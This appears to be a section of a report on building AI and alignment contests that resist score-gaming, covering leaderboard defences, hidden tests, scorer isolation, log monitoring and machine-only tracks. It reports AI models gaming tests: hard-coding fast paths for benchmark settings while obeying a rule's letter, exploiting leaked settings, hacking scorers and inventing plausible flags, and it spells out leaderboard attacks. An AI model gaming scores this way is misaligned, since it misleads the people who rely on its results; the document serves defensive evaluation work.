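Blum and Hardt tested the Ladder against a simple attack on a set of yes-or-no questions. The attacker submits many lists of random answers, keeps those that score above half, and takes a majority vote among them on each question. Each of these lists matches the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages. Their experiment used 4,000 test questions. With that many questions, an attacker who submits 1,000 random lists should end up with a final list that scores about 0.61 on an ordinary leaderboard, although its true accuracy is 0.50. The Ladder should keep the apparent score to about 0.53, roughly what the luckiest of the 1,000 lists would get.

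In general, for *k* submissions and *n* test questions, this attack produces an error on an ordinary leaderboard that grows in proportion to √(*k*/*n*). Blum and Hardt proved that the Ladder's error grows no faster than about

(log(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3),

however cleverly the entrant chooses each submission. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 multiplies the first error by ten and this limit by only about 1.1. Asking for a program instead of a list of answers doesn't prevent the attack, because a program can turn the text of each question into a random-looking answer.

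An organiser may not know what margin to set, so a second version calculates it from how much the new entry differs from the old one. Agents could exploit this version on a yes-or-no test by correcting two answers at once, which triggers an update. Correcting one answer raises the score by exactly the margin, which is just short of enough. The weak-to-strong agents, which worked out labels by changing one answer at a time, could have changed two instead. A fixed margin of 0.02 on 1,000 questions would require more than 20 net corrections to trigger an update.

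The Ladder's main drawback is that honest entrants can't see small, real improvements, though few of those may be worth seeing. Blum and Hardt recalculated the rankings of a Kaggle contest from 1,785 submissions, and only a few places in the top ten changed. Only two of the nine runners-up had differed significantly from the leader to begin with.

The simplest version also limits each team to one account, because a team with ten accounts would receive ten sets of scores. Cadenza Labs let each person join only one team, but such a rule is harder to enforce when one person can run many agents. Organisers can avoid the problem by comparing each entry with the scores already on the leaderboard instead of with the team's own best.

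If the judge is noisy, the organiser would first have to average several judgements of each entry. Without averaging, a margin wide enough to exceed the swings in Arcadia's essay scores would hide nearly every real improvement.

### The reusable holdout

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposes another way to limit what entrants learn. The entrant has a training set, and the organiser keeps a holdout set from the same source. When the entrant asks about a method, the organiser's program compares the method's accuracy on the two sets.

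- If the accuracies roughly agree, the program returns the training accuracy. The entrant already knew that figure and learns only that the holdout agrees with it.
- If they differ by more than a threshold, the program returns the holdout accuracy with some random noise added, and deducts one from a budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out.

An entrant can ask a very large number of questions if its methods hold up, but it will soon stop getting answers if it keeps over-tuning.

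To show the danger of an ordinary holdout, Dwork and colleagues generated 10,000 training rows and 10,000 holdout rows of pure noise, each with 10,000 measurements and a random label. A simulated analyst built a classifier from 500 measurements that seemed to predict the label in both sets. It scored over 63 percent on both sets, although no classifier could be right more than half the time on new rows. Testing on the holdout could no longer reveal the mistake because the analyst had used it to choose the measurements. With the reusable holdout and a threshold of 0.04, the reported accuracy was off by no more than about 0.04.

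The formal guarantee needs far more data than an alignment contest has. An organiser who wants errors below 0.1 on 1,000 questions, with 95 percent confidence and a budget of ten, would need about 17 million holdout rows under the theorem. Aletheia's Quest had 400 per dataset. The experiment worked with looser settings than the proof requires, so an organiser could use the method without the guarantee.

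The requirement that the two sets come from the same source is a bigger obstacle. An organiser who wants to test detectors on new kinds of lie can't also give entrants a matching training set. The Ladder is easier to adopt because it needs only the hidden answers. Neither method protects a contest whose hidden data resemble the public data too closely.

### A final test that agents can't anticipate

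Agents can fit their work to a test without seeing any of its answers. In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, Gallego (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 speed up programs for graphics chips. A search program kept each change that improved speed on a few known settings, then ran the final version on a setting not used in the search. Of 53 improvements, 16 did not carry over to that setting.

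In one case, Opus 4.7 added a fast path for what it called "the benchmark case". The program became eight times faster on the known settings and 10 percent slower on the hidden one. The instructions had forbidden hard-coding the setting's value. Opus 4.7 complied by having the program read the value as it ran and then choose the fast path.

Three of the task descriptions had revealed the hidden setting by mistake, and in each case at least one model wrote special code for it. When Gallego removed the disclosures and repeated the searches, the special code disappeared. One program that had been 2.3 times faster than the original on the hidden setting was now a third slower. Secrecy doesn't help when the hidden setting is a standard value that a model can guess. Unusual values worked better. Grid widths of 192 and 1536 exposed programs that the models had tuned for powers of two.

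For lie detection, this favours models and kinds of lie that no public dataset contains. Several hidden datasets in Aletheia's Quest seem to have been closely related to model organisms that were already public. New material is expensive (Cadenza Labs offered each dataset team up to $27,000, including computing costs), and it stops being new once entrants have studied it.

Testing in several domains helps identify methods that work in only one. One of the weak-to-strong methods did well on maths but worsened performance on code. Cadenza Labs planned to rank detectors by their average AUROC over all the hidden datasets, but an average can hide a serious failure. A detector that scores 0.95 on nine datasets and 0.35 on the tenth averages 0.89, even though it does worse than chance on the tenth. Publishing the score for every dataset requires no extra testing and lets users see such failures.

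Organisers should also retrain the winning entries from new random seeds and rank them by their average score, so that a lucky seed gives no advantage. If seeds typically move accuracy by half a point, the average of five new runs has a standard error of about 0.2 points. In Parameter Golf, five training runs would take 50 minutes per finalist. But new seeds don't reveal overfitting to the test questions, so the reruns should use new data as well.

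Find Evil! was a 2026 contest to build agents that investigate computer break-ins. Its organiser, the security training institute SANS, had 90 practitioners carry out 1,775 evaluations of 291 submissions. Before naming the winners, they reran the finalists' entries on evidence the teams had never seen. SANS promotes the results but gives no figures for how much the finalists' accuracy changed on the new evidence.

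### Keeping the scorer out of reach

An agent that can access the scoring program could change it or read the answers. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchJack, a coding agent that searches benchmarks for such weaknesses. BenchJack listed 219 flaws and found ways to get near-perfect scores on nine of ten popular agent benchmarks without solving any tasks. The most damaging flaws affected every task at once. Typically, the agent being tested ran in the same environment as the scorer, or the scorer relied on results that the agent could have altered.

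A second agent then tried to repair the benchmarks. It blocked nearly all the original exploits, but BenchJack found new ones when it ran again, and the share of vulnerable tasks had fallen by more than half in only four benchmarks. Further rounds on those four brought the share below 10 percent. The others had faults in their basic design that changes to the code couldn't fix.

Organisers should therefore separate the scorer from the entrants from the start, for example by running it on another machine that accepts an entry and returns only a score. BenchJack was told to look for exploits, so these results don't show how often ordinary entrants would use them. Separation doesn't stop agents from learning through the scores, as the weak-to-strong agents did with a remote scorer.

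A secure scorer can still give wrong scores. In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) audited two carefully maintained leaderboards using their published records. On one, a general-purpose agent scored 13 points lower than an agent built for airline customer service on tasks involving a database. The scorer had graded only about half of the general-purpose agent's conversations and recorded the rest as failures because they ended in a way that never triggered grading. The gap closed once those conversations were graded.

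Liu could find this error only because the maintainers had published the records. A contest can keep its scoring code fixed while entries are open, then publish the code and results. If someone finds an error, the organiser should regrade every entry with the corrected code, because even a correct fix can change the ranking.

### Reading how an entry came about

Organisers can ask for a description of each method before scoring it, as the study of ten alignment failures did. This stops entrants from inventing an explanation to suit the result, but someone still has to check the description against the code.

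Logs also show how many nearly identical runs came before the winning one. The final code doesn't reveal this number, and an agent's write-up may leave it out, as Epoch's researchers found. But logs are very long, so organisers will want models to help read them.

Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, tested how well monitoring models identify the exact commands that game the score in a record of an agent's work. Their benchmark, HackBench, contains 169 records of agents doing machine learning research, including some on a version of the weak-to-strong task. Every record includes at least one such command. The agent gamed the score without prompting in 41 records, and for the other 128 the researchers had a model insert the hack and alter the later output to match. The median record has over a million characters and 264 commands, only one of which is a hack.

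Claude Opus 5 did best. On average, it found 73 percent of the hacking commands in a record, and 70 percent of the commands it flagged were hacks. Its F1 score, which is high only when both figures are high, averaged 65 out of 100. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 53, and the weakest model scored 32.

An organiser's job is easier in one respect, because knowing that an entry needs a closer look may be enough. But HackBench contains no honest records, so it can't show how often a monitor would accuse an honest entrant. It may also leave out the hardest natural cases, because GPT-5.6 Sol screened the records for candidates before people checked them, and any hack Sol missed was unlikely to get in.

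These results support using a model to sort entries, as OpenAI did in Parameter Golf, and having people read the logs of likely winners. They don't justify disqualifying anyone based only on a model's classification. Some cases need an expert in the task. Li and colleagues report that METR, which evaluates AI systems, needed the maintainer of a model-training speed contest to separate brittle tricks from real improvements.

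A ban on gaming the score is the easiest rule to adopt. In Li and colleagues' early trials, agents rarely gamed it when their instructions prohibited doing so. Gallego's results suggest that the ban should state the contest's purpose, because a model can follow a narrow rule about code and still defeat the rule's aim.

### Who should write the test

Using agents to write tests could be much cheaper than paying teams of people. In Li and colleagues' AutoBenchmark system, a model called Muse Spark 1.1 wrote a benchmark of ten research tasks and revised it over ten rounds, trying to make tasks that AI solvers would fail. Solvers would also fail impossible tasks, so another copy of the model checked each version for correctness, feasibility and usefulness.

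When Muse Spark chose the subject itself, it produced a benchmark on which Claude Opus 5 scored 98 out of 100, so a contest could hardly use it to rank strong entrants. The researchers then asked for a benchmark on judging whether authors' replies resolve peer reviewers' criticisms. Opus 5 scored 83.1 on the version Muse Spark wrote from one sentence of direction and 65.9 on the version it wrote from detailed instructions and a hand-picked set of sources. On a second subject, avoiding research ideas that had already failed, detailed direction lowered the score only from 90.7 to 84.4.

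The experiment can't separate the effect of the instructions from that of the sources. Also, only one run had no direction, and its subject was different from those of the other runs. But advice partway through a run also helped. On a third benchmark, about bugs that quietly make training worse, three instructions from a person lowered Muse Spark's own score to 64.2, compared with 88.1 in a copy of the run that continued without them.

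Difficulty alone is a poor measure of a test's quality. One version of the peer-review benchmark had the lowest score so far, but it failed the checks because its tasks weren't feasible. The checks also caught a version whose files contained notes that gave away the answers. Muse Spark was checking its own work, though, so it could have missed faults that a person would notice.

The way a benchmark is selected could also make a contest unfair. The system kept the benchmark versions on which Muse Spark did worst, so entrants using that model might be at a disadvantage. On the final peer-review benchmark, Muse Spark scored 43.5, barely more than a much smaller model that had no part in the selection (39.1). An organiser could reduce this problem by using models from several companies to select the benchmark, but people would still need to choose what it should measure and check a sample of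 its tasks.

### A contest for machines only

DARPA, a research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran its AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025 for systems that find and repair security flaws in open-source software on their own. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports that 42 teams competed in the semifinal and seven reached the final. Each finalist had $85,000 for cloud computing and $50,000 for language models. The systems worked on 53 software projects for about 143 hours, during which teams had no access to their systems.

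A repair earned three to six points, while an input that proved a flaw existed earned one or two. Teams got full points for an immediate answer and half for one at the last minute. The organisers tested each repair against the inputs all the teams had found, so a repair that blocked only its own team's example could fail.

There was also a penalty for inaccurate submissions. It was negligible for a system that was right 90 percent of the time, but a system lost 6 percent of its score at 50 percent accuracy and 13 percent at 40 percent. These figures fit the formula

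penalty = (1 − accuracy)⁴,

under which a system with only one correct submission in ten would lose about 66 percent. An auditing game could use a similar penalty to make guessing expensive. It wouldn't suit lie detectors ranked by AUROC, because their submissions aren't simply right or wrong.

Equal budgets stop a rich team from buying more attempts, but the seven budgets in this contest came to $945,000, not counting prizes. An alignment contest could be much cheaper. At $4 an hour each, the five agents on one team in the ten-failures study would cost about $960 in model time over 48 hours, plus the cost of chips.

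The organisers also held three unscored rounds under the same conditions as the final. Zhang and colleagues report that these rounds exposed problems that would have caused failures in the final. Such rounds matter more when people can't intervene, because a small software fault could waste a team's whole budget.

Organisers could enforce the ban on human help because each system ran in an isolated network and submitted its own results. If a ban covers only producing answers, people can still choose among them. Feng and colleagues read the first FirstProof rules as allowing human experts to pick the best of several AI solutions. A machine-only contest should require the system to make that choice. Even then, the result reflects the work of the people who designed the system, which in this case took as much as two years.

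### A contest that banned AI

RITSEC, a student security club at the Rochester Institute of Technology, tried to keep agents out of its 2026 capture-the-flag hacking contest, in which teams solve security puzzles to find short pieces of text called flags. Entrants could ask a language model to explain a general concept but couldn't use one to solve a puzzle.

The organisers looked for several signs of AI use. They designed some puzzles to take a competent person 20 to 30 minutes and a model almost no time, and they required teams to submit each flag as soon as they found it, so a very fast team couldn't explain its speed by saying it had saved up its flags. They also asked teams they suspected to explain their solutions, and many replied with obviously model-written text. The clearest sign was a wrong but plausible flag. Models sometimes invent one when they can't solve a puzzle, and some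 teams submitted these without checking them.

About 800 teams took part, and the organisers disqualified just over 100. Among the 50 highest-ranked teams on an international list, 36 entered and 28 were disqualified. About twenty teams appealed, and one succeeded. Some teams hadn't read the rule, and in others a few members had used models without telling their teammates.

The true number of violations was probably higher, because the organisers concentrated on teams near the top. They may also have disqualified some honest teams, since they judged the appeals themselves and had no independent way to check who had used a model. Enforcement took continual work during the contest, and the organisers don't know whether their methods will still work in a year.

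### Should there be separate tracks?

A track without AI would give people a place to learn and compete without having to match software that works all night. It would also provide the comparison group without agents that Aletheia's Quest and Parameter Golf lacked. KalmarCTF, another hacking contest, had a separate scoreboard for teams that declared they had made little use of language models. That scoreboard carried no prizes, so teams had little reason to lie.

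The argument against such a track is that nobody can police it for long. RITSEC's best evidence came from careless mistakes, such as submitting an invented flag, and more capable models will make fewer of them. Research contests are even harder to police because they last for weeks, entrants do most of the work on their own computers, and good ideas take no standard amount of time, so a fast result is weak evidence that an agent produced it. A strict ban would mainly burden people who obey it. It could also exclude the best lie detector if an agent helped build it, which would defeat the purpose of a safety contest.

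These objections don't apply to a machine-only track, because organisers can run the agents on their own computers with a fixed budget and no human access. An alignment contest could therefore have one track for agents alone and an open track for any mixture of people and software, both using the same hidden test. It could add a voluntary list of entries made without AI, as KalmarCTF did, but should not award prize money for it. Some people would still lie to improve their reputation, so the list would be only a rough guide to what people can do without AI.
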